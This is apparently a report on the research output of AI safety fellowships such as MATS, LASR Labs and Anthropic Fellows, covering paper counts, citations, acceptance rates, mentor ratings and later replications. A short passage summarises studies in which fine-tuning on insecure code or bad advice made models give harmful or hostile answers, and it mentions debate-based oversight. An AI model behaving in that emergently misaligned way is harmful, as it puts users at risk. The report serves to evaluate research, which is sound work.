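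## How much the fellowships publish

MATS fellows had co-authored more than 215 publications by September 2026. Of the fellows in the four cohorts from winter 2023–24 to summer 2025, 69% had at least one paper by May 2026. Both figures come from MATS.

### MATS's running total

MATS states its total number of papers nearly every time it advertises, so its advertisements give a rough history of the count. When MATS invited applications for the winter 2026 cohort, it reported more than 115 papers. It reported more than 150 in its call for summer 2026, which closed on January 18, and more than 160 in its guide for applicants. On June 3, Dhan (2026) put the total above 200 in *Apply by Jun. 7*, a notice to a mailing list on discrete mathematics and algorithms. *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open* gives 215, and MATS's home page still had that figure on December 5.

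| Date | Papers | Citations | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 115+ (arXiv only) | 5,200+ | 32 |
| Around January 2026 | 150+ | 7,400+ | 37 |
| Early 2026 | 160+ | 7,800+ | 40 |
| June 3, 2026 | 200+ | 12,300+ | Not given |
| By September 6, 2026 | 215+ | 17,000+ | Not given |
| December 5, 2026 | 215+ | 17,000+ | 59 |

Some of the growth comes from a change in what MATS counts. The 2025 figure covers only papers on arXiv. Ryan Kidd, answering fundraising questions for MATS, reported more than 120 arXiv papers for 446 alumni and an h-index of 37. The summer 2026 call has the same number of fellows and the same h-index, but more than 150 papers. About 30 of those papers were therefore probably not on arXiv, and the real increase since 2025 was smaller than the table shows.

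By the summer, MATS was counting "publications" instead of papers. Its research page includes an essay on why a universal basic income would not solve the problems of a world without jobs, and lists no fellow among the essay's authors. It is unclear whether the total of 215 includes such essays.

The total may also include work that fellows finished in later jobs, which an outsider can't easily separate from work done in the program. MATS's *Winter 2024* page, which covers the winter 2023–24 cohort, dates most of its papers August 17, 2026. One of them already has 449 citations, so this is clearly not the publication date.

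Between January and September 2026, the number of papers rose by about 43% and citations rose by about 130%. New papers take time to attract citations, so most of the new citations must be to older papers. The increase was especially large between June and September, perhaps partly because MATS updated old figures in August.

MATS has 215 publications and 631 alumni, or about one publication for every three people. This ratio is a poor measure of how many fellows publish, partly because several fellows can share a paper. Five from the winter 2023–24 cohort share one on training models to resist harmful behavior, which counts only once in MATS's total. Many of the 631 had also only recently finished the program.

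### How many fellows have a paper

MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, part of the May 2026 analysis of selection, has the best figures on individual fellows. MATS lists each fellow only under the last phase they attended in any cohort, so the table below adds together the two phases of each cohort.

| Cohort | Left after main program | Stayed for extension | Both together |
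|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (winter 2023–24) | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 33 of 51 (65%) |
| 6 (summer 2024) | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 57 of 75 (76%) |
| 7 (winter 2024–25) | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 56 of 73 (77%) |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 57 of 96 (59%) |
| 9 (winter 2026) | 12 of 87 (14%) | None listed yet | 12 of 87 (14%) |

These publication rates count any entry in MATS's tracker and don't separate preprints from workshop or main-track papers. MATS calls them "post-program publications" and lists later opportunities among the factors that affect them, so they reflect what alumni did after MATS as well as what they produced there.

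Adding the phases together matters because many more fellows now stay for the extension, which took in 44% of the people listed for cohort 6 and 78% of those listed for cohort 8. The 21 people who left cohort 8 after the main program may differ a lot from the 42 who left cohort 6 at the same point. Comparing only the main programs would show a fall from 62% to 48%, which partly reflects a change in who left after them.

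The table includes only 51 of the 63 fellows in cohort 5 (winter 2023–24). Some of the other 12 presumably returned for a later cohort, and the tracker may have missed others. If all 12 have papers, the cohort's rate is 71%, and if none do, it is 52%. The table is more complete for the later cohorts where MATS has published a headcount, with 73 of 77 fellows for cohort 7, 96 of 98 for cohort 8, and all 87 for cohort 9. Cohort 5 has had the most time to publish, but its rate is the least certain of the four. The groups are small enough that its 11-point gap with cohort 6 could easily be due to chance.

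In some groups, fellows with a paper usually have more than one. The median was three papers for fellows who stayed for cohort 6's extension and two for each phase of cohort 7. In every other group it was one or zero. Based on these figures, fellows' records for the five cohorts in the table contain at least 287 entries. That is well above the 200 or so papers MATS claimed for its whole history at the time, mainly because a paper by several fellows is counted in each of their records.

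### The effect of elapsed time

Cohort 9's 14% is almost no guide to how much those fellows will publish, because MATS counted their papers only six weeks after the symposium that closed their main program. MATS describes them as having had about six months to publish, which overstates the time they had. The fellows who went on to the extension had hardly started it, so all 87 appear under the main program.

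Cohort 8 has the same problem to a lesser degree, because some of its fellows were probably still in the extension when MATS counted publications. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* uses the same records and attributes the apparent decline in publication rates largely to later cohorts having had less time to publish. It also reports that mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 for cohorts 6 to 9, which gives no sign that fellows were getting worse.

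MATS received 123 responses to an alumni survey in the third quarter of 2025 and could match 106 of them to a cohort. Among the 33 respondents from cohort 8, 12 (36%) reported a publication, compared with 59% of the whole cohort in MATS's tracker the following May. The rate for cohort 7 hardly changed, from 22 of 30 respondents (73%) in the survey to 77% in the tracker. This pattern is consistent with most fellows who publish doing so within about a year.

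The survey also gives a reason to doubt MATS's explanation. Respondents from cohort 7 had reached 73% less than ten months after their program began, whereas cohort 8 was at 59% after about eleven, a difference that elapsed time alone can't explain. But the survey was voluntary, and MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, so cohort 7's true rate in 2025 was probably lower. (MATS counted missing answers as "no", which lowers the figures.) The two sources may also define a publication differently. Time is still the most likely reason for most of the gap, though some of it could reflect a real difference between cohorts.

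A fairer comparison would count only papers that appeared within the same period after each cohort's first day, such as 18 months. This would leave out cohorts 8 and 9 for now, but older cohorts would no longer look better just because they have had more time to publish.

### Fellows who stay for the extension

In every cohort, fellows who stayed for the extension were more likely to have a paper than those who left. The gap was largest in cohort 6, where 31 of 33 extension fellows (94%) had published, compared with 26 of the other 42 (62%). It was 22 percentage points in cohort 5, 15 in cohort 8 and 10 in cohort 7. Across all four cohorts, 75% of extension fellows and 59% of the others had a paper.

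The extra months probably produce some papers, but the two groups differed before the extension began. Fellows with promising results have more reason to apply, mentors are more willing to endorse them, and MATS then chooses among the applicants. The numbers in the table above could be the same even if the extension had no effect on who published. This would happen if 57 of the 75 fellows in cohort 6 were going to publish whether or not they stayed, and 31 of them joined the extension along with two of the other 18.

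The bias can also be in the opposite direction. A fellow who leaves after the main program to join a company's safety team may be a stronger researcher than one who stays, and may do excellent work that the company doesn't publish. It is hard to say how common this is.

Comparing cohorts 6 and 7 gives some reason to doubt that the extension raises a typical fellow's chance of publishing by anything like 32 points. The share of fellows who stayed for the extension rose from 44% to 63%, but the overall publication rate rose by only one point. A very large effect should have raised it more. However, cohort 7 had about six months less to publish, and two cohorts are too few to settle the question.

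Comparing fellows who narrowly got into the MATS extension with those who narrowly missed out would be more informative, but the second group is very small. In 2024, MATS turned down only 14 applicants for the extension, and acceptance rates have risen since.

### The 2024 extension study

MATS followed up with fellows about five months after the 2024 extension ended in July, and 18 of the 36 responded. In its retrospective on the extension, MATS reports that 75% had published their results in some form, counting forum posts and code as well as papers.

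The retrospective is inconsistent about how many fellows published a peer-reviewed paper. According to its summary, 75% of fellows published something, "of which 57% got accepted to a conference", which would be about 43% of all fellows. The main text says that about 57% of all fellows published a peer-reviewed paper.

The percentages fit the summary slightly better. Most of the study's career figures match a group of 18 respondents: 61% is 11 people, 22% is four and 17% is three. But 57% doesn't match any whole number out of 18, since ten people would be 56% and 11 would be 61%. It does match eight out of 14, and 14 out of 18 is 78%, which is close to "around 75%". If this reconstruction is right, eight of the 18 respondents, or 44%, had a peer-reviewed paper. MATS may have used a different set of responses, so this doesn't settle the question.

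Half of the 36 fellows did not respond. If 14 respondents had published something, the share for the whole cohort could be anywhere from 39%, if nobody else had, to 89%, if everyone else had. Fellows with a new paper to report may have been more willing to answer.

The May 2026 table gives a very similar figure, 76%, for the same extension, but this isn't independent confirmation. The table covers only 25 of the 36 fellows, and its compilers had almost a year and a half longer to find publications. The 2024 study also accepted forum posts and code, which are much easier to produce by a deadline.

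### Would the papers exist without MATS?

These rates don't measure how many papers MATS caused, because some fellows might have published anyway. Estimating the program's effect requires knowing how many papers fellows would have published without it.

The most direct evidence is a survey that MATS ran in early to mid-2024. It covered alumni of the programs from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them responded, a response rate of 46%. Of the respondents, 68% had published alignment research during or since the program. LessWrong posts were the most common kind of publication, at 45%. Asked about the program's effect, 78% said that their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it.

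This 78% presumably refers to people who answered a question about a particular publication. It can't refer to all respondents, because that would be 56 people and only about 49 had published anything. If all 49 answered the question, 78% would be about 38 people, or just over half of all respondents.

The bigger problem is that MATS reports "possibly" and "probably" together, though they mean very different things. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that they would not have written their post without MATS could reasonably answer "possibly". The published figure is consistent with MATS having been necessary for about 11 of the publications, if all 38 people meant 30%, or for about 30, if they all meant 80%.

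One in ten said that MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. Only 8% said it had made the quality "much higher". These low figures don't necessarily contradict the 78%, because someone who would never have written the paper without MATS has no other publication date to compare it with.

Some alumni described drawbacks. One said that writing a research proposal and preparing a five-minute talk had taken a lot of time from research. Another had paused a PhD to do unrelated work at MATS, which slightly harmed their relationship with their supervisor. A third would probably have spent some of the time working on agent foundations anyway. Any estimate of the program's effect on publishing has to subtract the papers that people would have written elsewhere, even if those papers would have been on other subjects.

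The survey is good evidence that many early alumni thought MATS had helped them publish, but weak evidence of how many publications it caused. People who had a good experience were probably more likely to answer, and anyone who has just spent months in a program will find it hard to imagine what they would have done without it. The survey also gives more information about forum posts than about conference papers. It covers a period when MATS was much smaller and offered a shorter extension, so the effect on recent fellows could be larger or smaller.

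The 2025 alumni survey included a question about how MATS had helped, but not about papers in particular. MATS reports that 32 respondents chose better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS wrote in its summary that alumni named skills less often than connections and credentials, but skills came first on its own list. Better skills could lead directly to more papers, while a stronger résumé or a reference would do so only indirectly, by helping someone get a research job.

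The effect on the field is even harder to estimate. If a fellow hadn't been available, the mentor might have given the idea to a student or colleague, or written the paper alone. The time mentors took from their other projects also reduces the gain. Other groups may be working on the same question, as Anthropic was with sparse autoencoders. A paper can matter a lot to the fellow's career even if the field would have had the same result a few months later.

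MATS could learn more by following the people it nearly admitted. For summer 2026, it put about 63 applicants on a waiting list after mentors had ranked them. In two years it could compare their publications with those of the 126 people who received offers. Applicants with offers generally ranked higher, so the fairest comparison would be between people whom the same mentor ranked next to each other. The groups are also small enough that, if about 70% of people in both would normally publish, a difference of less than 14 percentage points could easily be chance. Some people on the waiting list will have joined another fellowship, so their results wouldn't show how often people publish without a program.

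### Output from other programs

Other fellowships also report their publications, but almost every one counts something different.

The Anthropic Fellows Program began with the most ambitious goal. Anthropic originally announced a six-month program and aimed for every fellow to produce a paper as first or joint first author. In an advertisement for cohorts starting in July 2026, Anthropic said that over 80% of earlier fellows had "produced papers". By the autumn, it said that over 65% of its fellows had published work from their fellowship.

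This isn't necessarily a decline. Someone can produce a paper without publishing it, and the later figure may include people who had just finished or were still in the program. It may also include work other than papers, since one of Anthropic's examples is an open-source tool for tracing a model's internal steps. The program is two months shorter than it was at first, so fellows have less time to finish. Anthropic's 65% is stricter than MATS's 69% in that it covers only work from the fellowship itself.

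LASR Labs counts papers by team. It says that four of its five teams in 2023 had a paper accepted by a NeurIPS workshop or by ICLR, and that NeurIPS workshops accepted all five of its papers in 2024. *LASR Labs Summer 2026 applications are open* reports that NeurIPS accepted half of the papers from the spring 2025 cohort. If every team member is an author and every team gets a paper accepted, the cohort's publication rate is 100%. But with three or four people in a team, five papers represent the work of 15 to 20 people. Since each person works for 13 weeks, one paper takes 39 to 52 weeks of participants' time.

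These rates are high partly because the program requires every team to write a paper. A MATS fellow, by contrast, can spend the same three months on a policy memo, or abandon a project that isn't working, and still meet the fellowship's requirements.

SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* tells applicants that most projects result in papers, which is difficult to reconcile with the totals from Kairos, the nonprofit that runs SPAR. An unofficial copy of Kairos's home page lists more than 800 people supported and more than 50 publications. It also lists 80 projects and 309 participants for autumn 2025, or about four people per project. At that ratio, 800 people would have worked on about 200 projects, or about four for every publication. Projects from the latest round would not have had time to publish, and some teams may write papers that they never post. Even so, "most" seems optimistic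 if it refers to published papers. SPAR is part-time, so a lower rate than at a full-time program would not be surprising.

AI Safety Camp's organizers have said they don't aim for papers at selective conferences, and that the camp exists mainly to let people outside the field try research. By early 2024 they had listed about 50 outputs from past camps, including forum posts. Counting only papers would miss much of what participants produce, but comparing all 50 outputs with MATS's papers would overstate the camp's relative output.

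Pivotal does not appear to have published a comparable rate. It has about 25 fellows at a time. It offers up to six months of further funding for strong projects, so its fellows have much the same timetable as those at MATS.

| Program | Reported output | Unit | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, cohorts 5–8 | 69% | Fellows | Any publication in MATS's tracker, including later work |
| Anthropic Fellows, earlier figure | Over 80% | Fellows | Having "produced papers" |
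| Anthropic Fellows, autumn 2026 | Over 65% | Fellows | Published work from the fellowship |
| LASR Labs, 2023 | 4 of 5 | Teams | Acceptance by a NeurIPS workshop or ICLR |
| LASR Labs, 2024 | 5 of 5 | Papers | Acceptance by a NeurIPS workshop |
| SPAR | "Most" | Projects | A paper, not necessarily published |
| AI Safety Camp, to early 2024 | About 50 | Outputs | Papers, forum posts and other work |
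| Pivotal | No comparable figure | – | – |

MATS and Anthropic's fellowship define their publication rates most similarly, and the rates are close. Most MATS fellows now stay much longer than Anthropic's. But MATS also counts papers from later jobs and includes fellows in policy and theory, who may publish less often or in other forms. The percentages are too rough to show which program is more productive.

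## How good the papers are

A four-page workshop paper and a prizewinning main-track paper count equally toward a publication rate. The number of fellows who have published at a leading conference is a better guide to quality, and MATS asked about this in its 2025 alumni survey.

### Papers at leading conferences

MATS reports the answers as percentages for each phase of each cohort. The table converts them into numbers of people, because most of the groups are very small.

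| Cohort | Main program only | Stayed for extension | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (summer 2023) | 3 of 10 (30%) | None listed | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| 5 (winter 2023–24) | 4 of 6 (67%) | 3 of 4 (75%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| 6 (summer 2024) | 4 of 11 (36%) | 6 of 12 (50%) | 10 of 23 (43%) |
| 7 (winter 2024–25) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 2 of 15 (13%) | 4 of 18 (22%) | 6 of 33 (18%) |

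Of 106 respondents, 35 (33%) said they had a paper at a top conference. Among those who stayed for the extension, the share fell from 50% in cohort 6 to 30% in cohort 7 and 22% in cohort 8. These groups are so small that chance alone could produce the decline. The 95% confidence interval is 21% to 79% for the cohort 6 group and 6% to 48% for the cohort 8 group.

The survey's bias toward successful alumni matters here too. MATS's publication tracker lists 33 fellows who stayed for cohort 6's extension, but the survey includes only 12 of them. The true share with a top-conference paper could be anywhere from 18%, if none of the other 21 had one, to 82%, if all of them did.

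Having had less time to publish makes the later cohorts look worse. Cohort 8 began in June 2025, a few weeks after the NeurIPS deadline, and ICLR did not announce its next decisions until January 2026. A paper begun at MATS that summer could not have had a main-track decision from NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR by the end of September, whereas cohort 6 had been able to submit to all three by that date. Given this timing, the six people from cohort 8 who reported a top-conference paper were probably counting earlier work or workshop papers.

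### What an acceptance is worth

The table shows each conference's latest published main-track figures. They come from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), ICML's fact sheet (2026) and ICLR's retrospective (2026).

| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |
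| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |

ICLR's acceptance rate depends on whether withdrawn papers are counted. ICLR accepted 39% of the 13,763 papers that got a decision, but authors withdrew another 5,042, and authors often withdraw after bad reviews. ICLR has also become harder to get into, since it accepted a larger share of all submissions in 2025, 32%.

An acceptance means that several reviewers and a senior reviewer judged a paper better than most of its competitors. But authors can resubmit after a rejection. If a paper had a 25% chance each time, and the decisions were independent, its chance of getting in within three attempts would be 58%. Weak papers tend to keep failing, so the real figure for an average paper is probably lower. A fellow who has funding for another year of submissions is still more likely to get a paper into a top conference than an equally good fellow who takes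 a job and stops submitting.

Acceptance also depends partly on luck. In 2021, NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 23% of these papers, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A single acceptance or rejection is therefore weak evidence of how good a fellow's paper is. A program's acceptance rate over many papers would be stronger evidence, but MATS does not appear to have published one, and it can't be calculated from the survey, which counts people and doesn't record how many papers they submitted.

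The 2026 ICLR results may be noisier than usual. During the discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in the review website and released the names of authors and reviewers for many submissions. After reports of collusion and threats, ICLR froze the discussion and restored the scores that reviewers had given before authors replied. It also assigned new area chairs (senior reviewers), who had to estimate how each discussion would have ended. ICLR found that decisions followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years. But a fellow whose new experiments had won over a skeptical reviewer now depended on the new area chair to take that into account.

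Workshop papers have no comparable acceptance rate because each workshop runs its own call for papers and sets its own standard. NeurIPS (2026) chose 102 workshops from 454 valid proposals, or about 22%, but that rate measures competition to organize a workshop. LASR Labs' perfect record at NeurIPS workshops in 2024 shows that its teams could produce work that specialists wanted to discuss, but not how the same papers would have done on the main track.

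### Citations

Citations measure how much other researchers use or discuss a paper. The table gives the mean number of citations per fellow in the tracker that MATS analyzed in May 2026, including fellows who had published nothing.

| Cohort | Left after main program | Stayed for extension |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (winter 2023–24) | 41.7 | 45.9 |
| 6 (summer 2024) | 33.0 | 37.8 |
| 7 (winter 2024–25) | 10.3 | 18.9 |
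| 8 (summer 2025) | 0.9 | 8.3 |
| 9 (winter 2026) | 2.2 | None listed yet |

The extension fellows in cohort 5 have more than five times as many citations as those in cohort 8, mostly because their papers are older. Cohort 5 started in January 2024, 17 months before cohort 8. Citations usually take months to appear, because other researchers have to read a paper, do their own work and write it up first. A fair comparison would count only the citations each paper received in, say, its first year.

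Cohort 9 shows how unstable these means are. Six weeks after the main program ended, its 87 fellows had about 190 citations in total, although only 12 of them had a paper. The 21 people who left cohort 8 after the main program had about 19 in total, although their cohort was seven months older. One or two popular papers could explain the whole difference. In a group of 25 fellows, a paper with 449 citations, like the one from winter 2023–24, adds about 18 to the group's mean for each fellow who is an author. A median would show what a typical fellow achieved, but MATS gives medians only for the number of papers.

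MATS's advertisements use the h-index, the largest number h for which h papers have at least h citations each. Suppose a program has five papers with 449, 60, 12, 3 and 1 citations. Four have at least three citations, but only three have at least four, so the h-index is 3. The mean number of citations is 105, largely because of the most cited paper.

MATS's h-index rose from 37 to 59 during 2026. This means that 59 of its 215 publications have at least 59 citations each, while the other 156 could have anywhere from none to 59. The h-index is less sensitive to one very successful paper, but it doesn't reflect anything below the cutoff. It never falls unless someone corrects the data, and it rises as old papers collect citations, so the increase during 2026 doesn't show that recent papers are better.

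### Mentors' ratings

Mentors know the work much better than a conference reviewer does, but they are judging people they chose and projects they often suggested. Halfway through the winter 2023–24 program, mentors told Rocket and colleagues that 77% of 56 fellows could publish a first-author paper at a top conference. They also thought that 23 fellows could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team and that nine could found a new research organization.

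The question was what each fellow could do within a year "if they wanted to", so the forecast is almost impossible to disprove, but it looks optimistic. More than two years later, at most 71% of that cohort had a publication of any kind in MATS's tracker, let alone a first-author paper at a top conference. Some fellows will have preferred other work, but probably too few to explain the whole gap.

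The mentors' marks for technical skill raise a similar doubt. The mean was 7.4 out of 10, on a scale where 5 was average for a researcher in the field and 10 was world class. Taken literally, that mark puts the typical fellow well above the average researcher after about five weeks. Mentors also tended to rate fellows higher than fellows rated themselves.

Forum readers had already raised this problem with an earlier cohort. MATS had announced that mentors gave 94% of fellows at least 7 out of 10 when asked how much they wanted the research to continue. One reader objected that people generally treat 7 and 8 as neutral scores, so the result sounded more like a 6% failure rate than a 94% success rate. Another thought the summary oversold the program. MATS replied that on its scale, 5 meant the mentor was unsure and 10 meant they would be very disappointed if the research stopped, and that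 28% of projects received a 9 and 18% a 10. A MATS mentor added that they gave 7s and 8s to people they were excited about and felt bad giving anything higher unless it was obviously justified.

MATS's reply is partly reasonable, because if 46% of projects got a 9 or 10, mentors were enthusiastic about many of them. But the exchange shows that a mentor and a reader can interpret the same 7 quite differently, and two mentors presumably can too.

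Later ratings have the same weakness. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* compares cohorts by the average of four marks: skill in the field, execution of research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission.

| Cohort | Fellows rated | Mean | Middle half of ratings | Rated 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 95 | 7.20 | 6.38–8.12 | 22% |
| 7 | 76 | 7.34 | 6.50–8.00 | 33% |
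| 8 | 106 | 7.16 | 6.56–7.75 | 25% |
| 9 | 93 | 7.52 | 6.75–8.25 | 40% |

The mean rating hardly changes from cohort to cohort, but the share of fellows with high ratings varies considerably. Cohort 9 did best on both measures, perhaps because its fellows were better or because new mentors had more generous standards. If mentors compare each fellow with other recent fellows, the average would stay level even if everyone improved.

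The four marks also contain less information than they seem to. MATS found that a single factor, probably the mentor's overall impression, accounts for 60–70% of the variation in them. If the marks were unrelated, the largest factor would account for only about 25%. A high mark for carrying out research is therefore weak evidence of the quality of the experiments in particular.

One alumnus who attended both cohort 4 and cohort 8 guessed that quality had fallen slightly. He met excellent people in cohort 8 but did not think they were stronger than those in cohort 4. He saw more very impressive people in cohort 4, but also more very incompetent ones. Another commenter suggested that early cohorts varied more because MATS first selected people for their interest in a niche subject and later for coding skill. If the best few fellows do most of the important research, the early cohorts could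 have achieved more even if their average fellow was weaker.

This is one person's memory of people he met two years apart, and the explanation for it is mostly speculation. MATS has no comparable ratings for cohort 4. The range of the middle half of ratings did narrow, from 1.74 points in cohort 6 to 1.19 in cohort 8, but it widened to 1.5 in cohort 9. The comparison is mainly useful as a reminder that a stable average can hide changes among the very best fellows.

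### Later tests of activation steering

The most informative evidence about a method comes from other people trying to use it. The Llama 2 steering paper by Panickssery and colleagues reported the average effect of a steering vector on 50 questions per behavior. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to about 40 datasets and measured its effect on each question separately. The effects varied widely, and in several datasets steering moved the model in the wrong direction on almost half of the questions, which a positive average had hidden.

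*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested whether better prompts would solve the problem. It compared vectors made from seven types of prompt. Every type worked on average, but each often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual questions, and none was clearly the best.

*AxBench* (2025), by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compared steering with other methods on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. The task was to make the model bring a given concept into its answer while following the user's instructions and writing fluently. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.89 on average. Steering scored 0.24 with a vector made by subtracting average activations, essentially the Llama 2 method, and 0.17 with a feature from a sparse autoencoder.

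The same subtraction was much better at detecting concepts than at inserting them. Its average AUC was 0.94 (chance is 0.5), compared with about 0.70 for the sparse autoencoder features. The steering result seriously weakens the hope that vectors would replace prompts. It is less damaging to the Llama 2 paper, which got its best results by combining a vector with a prompt and studied general tendencies such as refusal rather than narrow topics.

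### Later tests of sparse autoencoders

Cunningham and colleagues had shown that sparse autoencoders find features that are easier to describe than those from some simpler methods. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues asked whether the features are useful. One co-author, Neel Nanda, has supervised many fellows' work on these tools. The team trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on 113 datasets and made the task harder in realistic ways, such as by providing very few examples or mislabeling some of them.

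Probes that used autoencoder features sometimes performed best on individual datasets. But when the researchers chose the most promising method for each dataset, adding autoencoders to the options produced no consistent improvement over ordinary probes. Autoencoders also appeared to be good at exposing faulty datasets, but the researchers then got similar results with simpler tools.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, challenges the original claim more directly. On synthetic data with known features, autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation but recovered only 9% of the true features. On real models, the researchers compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose important parts they had fixed at random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones. They were also nearly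 as good for classification (0.69 against 0.72) and slightly better at making targeted changes to a model's behavior (0.73 against 0.72). So a high interpretability score is poor evidence that the model really uses a feature.

Some later results are more favorable. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) separated features that respond to a concept in the input from those that affect the output. Removing features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective, and competitive with methods that learn from labeled examples. The poor *AxBench* result may therefore be partly due to choosing the wrong features.

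### Did peer review catch the problems?

The published versions suggest that peer review caught only some of these weaknesses. The Llama 2 paper includes a fair comparison with prompts, but a forum commenter had asked for that months before the conference. The paper reports averages but not how often steering backfires on individual questions. A reviewer could have asked for that number without requesting new experiments, since the researchers already had the model's answer to every question.

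The autoencoder paper is harder to fault. It compared its features with random directions and two standard statistical methods, which were sensible baselines in 2023. The later tests needed a large collection of classification tasks and a more demanding random baseline. Reviewers mainly judge whether the experiments support a paper's claims, and this paper claimed that autoencoder features were easier to interpret than the alternatives, which was less than other people hoped for from the method.

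Prizes don't prove that a paper is good either. ACL gave the Llama 2 paper an outstanding paper award in August 2024, a month after Tan and colleagues posted a preprint reporting that its method was unreliable. ICML gave a best paper award that year to *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Khan, Hughes and colleagues, which came out of Ethan Perez's MATS stream. In the study, two language models argued for different answers to a question about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help.

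Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), using language models as judges. Debate again helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone. The original result therefore held up in similar conditions but did not clearly extend to others.

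The 2025 paper on misalignment from narrow training, which has a MATS fellow as second author, has done better. Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time on a selected set. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect with bad advice instead of code, in models with as few as 500 million parameters. Their models gave coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 67% for the earlier open models. Nanda supervised this project too, so it came from the same research community, but it used different data and models.

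No conference appears to have retracted any of these papers. This is only weak evidence that they are sound, because machine learning conferences rarely retract papers, and researchers usually correct an earlier result by publishing a new one.

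## Is the work published too fast?

Fellows have a strong career incentive to publish quickly. When Rocket and colleagues surveyed the summer 2023 cohort at the end of its program, 75% still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment. Over 60% of the following winter's cohort told them the same. That winter's fellows made the most progress on other obstacles: finding mentors and collaborators, getting experience with a particular research agenda, and writing grant proposals. A ten-week program can help with all of these, but a conference paper usually takes longer. MATS does not appear to have published a newer figure.

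References, contacts and a fellowship's name can help fellows get hired, as papers do. One fellow, who came to MATS in January 2026 with no PhD, no formal research experience and no first-author paper at a leading conference, concluded that earning a good reference from a mentor was far more valuable than spending the time on job applications. This fellow also found that being a MATS fellow was enough to create opportunities. In *My reflections on doing a research fellowship*, a Pivotal fellow reports the same benefit from Pivotal's name and considers meeting people more valuable than finishing the research. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, which reports the 2024 alumni survey, found that 54% of respondents had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round. They said MATS had given them skills and credentials that employers recognize, but the figures don't separate the effect of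 papers from that of references or the MATS name. Papers also have the advantage that any employer can read them, while a reference helps mainly with employers who know the mentor.

### Short projects and safe questions

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an alignment researcher, argued on LessWrong that MATS pushes newcomers toward "streetlighty" research, a reference to the joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. In Benson-Tilsen's view, the pressure continues after the program because fellows have to apply for the extension, write a grant proposal and decide which organization to join. Someone with $30,000 a year and no program might instead think about alignment from scratch and have a small chance of discovering something important.

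A MATS organizer disagreed about the program's value, saying that new researchers benefit enormously from good mentors and from peers who criticize their ideas. But the organizer agreed that fellows shouldn't feel pushed to write competitive grant applications so early, and wanted some to have one or two years to explore. The MATS Residency now offers up to two years, but not to the beginners Benson-Tilsen was worried about.

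There is some evidence that the research has shifted in the direction he describes. One LessWrong commenter judged that only two of the five mentors in a recent MATS track on agency were trying to work out the basic principles of what an agent is. The commenter counted six mentors in roughly that area in an early cohort, which had fewer mentors overall. But the short program may not be the cause. Another commenter pointed out that mentors themselves increasingly want to do experiments, and thought MATS should let them choose fellows accordingly.

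These commenters also disagreed about what the field lacks. One said most senior researchers have more good ideas than they can carry out, which would make short, well-defined projects sensible work for newcomers. Another replied that nobody has an idea likely to solve alignment, so good ideas must be scarce. If the second commenter is right, a program could publish many sound papers without making much progress on alignment.

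A related complaint is that researchers in a hurry don't check their work carefully enough. An organizer of AI Safety Camp, responding to an article in Transformer, a publication about AI, wrote that the safety community has a startup mindset and spends too little time testing its reasoning and assumptions. The winter 2026 fellow estimated that most of the cohort worked 10 to 12 hours each weekday and another 2 to 8 over the weekend. The fellow found this surprisingly sustainable, but repeated some mistakes when setting up experiments and had to rerun the experiments. One reader worried that people working so intensely would find it hard to judge whether their project was worth doing.

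Some fellows can take their time choosing a question, even in a fixed term. This fellow's mentors, Alex Turner and Alex Cloud, let their fellows spend about five of the 12 weeks on small experiments before settling on a project. The fellow believed most other streams allowed two weeks at most. This leaves only seven weeks for the project, which makes the extension more important. The Pivotal fellow advises others not to feel pressured to finish everything during the program, since most people in it completed their projects afterwards. Pivotal says about 70% of its recent fellows received funded extensions.

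Deadlines also seem unlikely to explain the weaknesses that later researchers found in fellows' papers. The researchers who steered Llama 2, for example, had about a year between their first forum post and the conference, which was plenty of time to report how often steering backfired. They probably didn't think to do so, or didn't consider it important.

### More time and more compute

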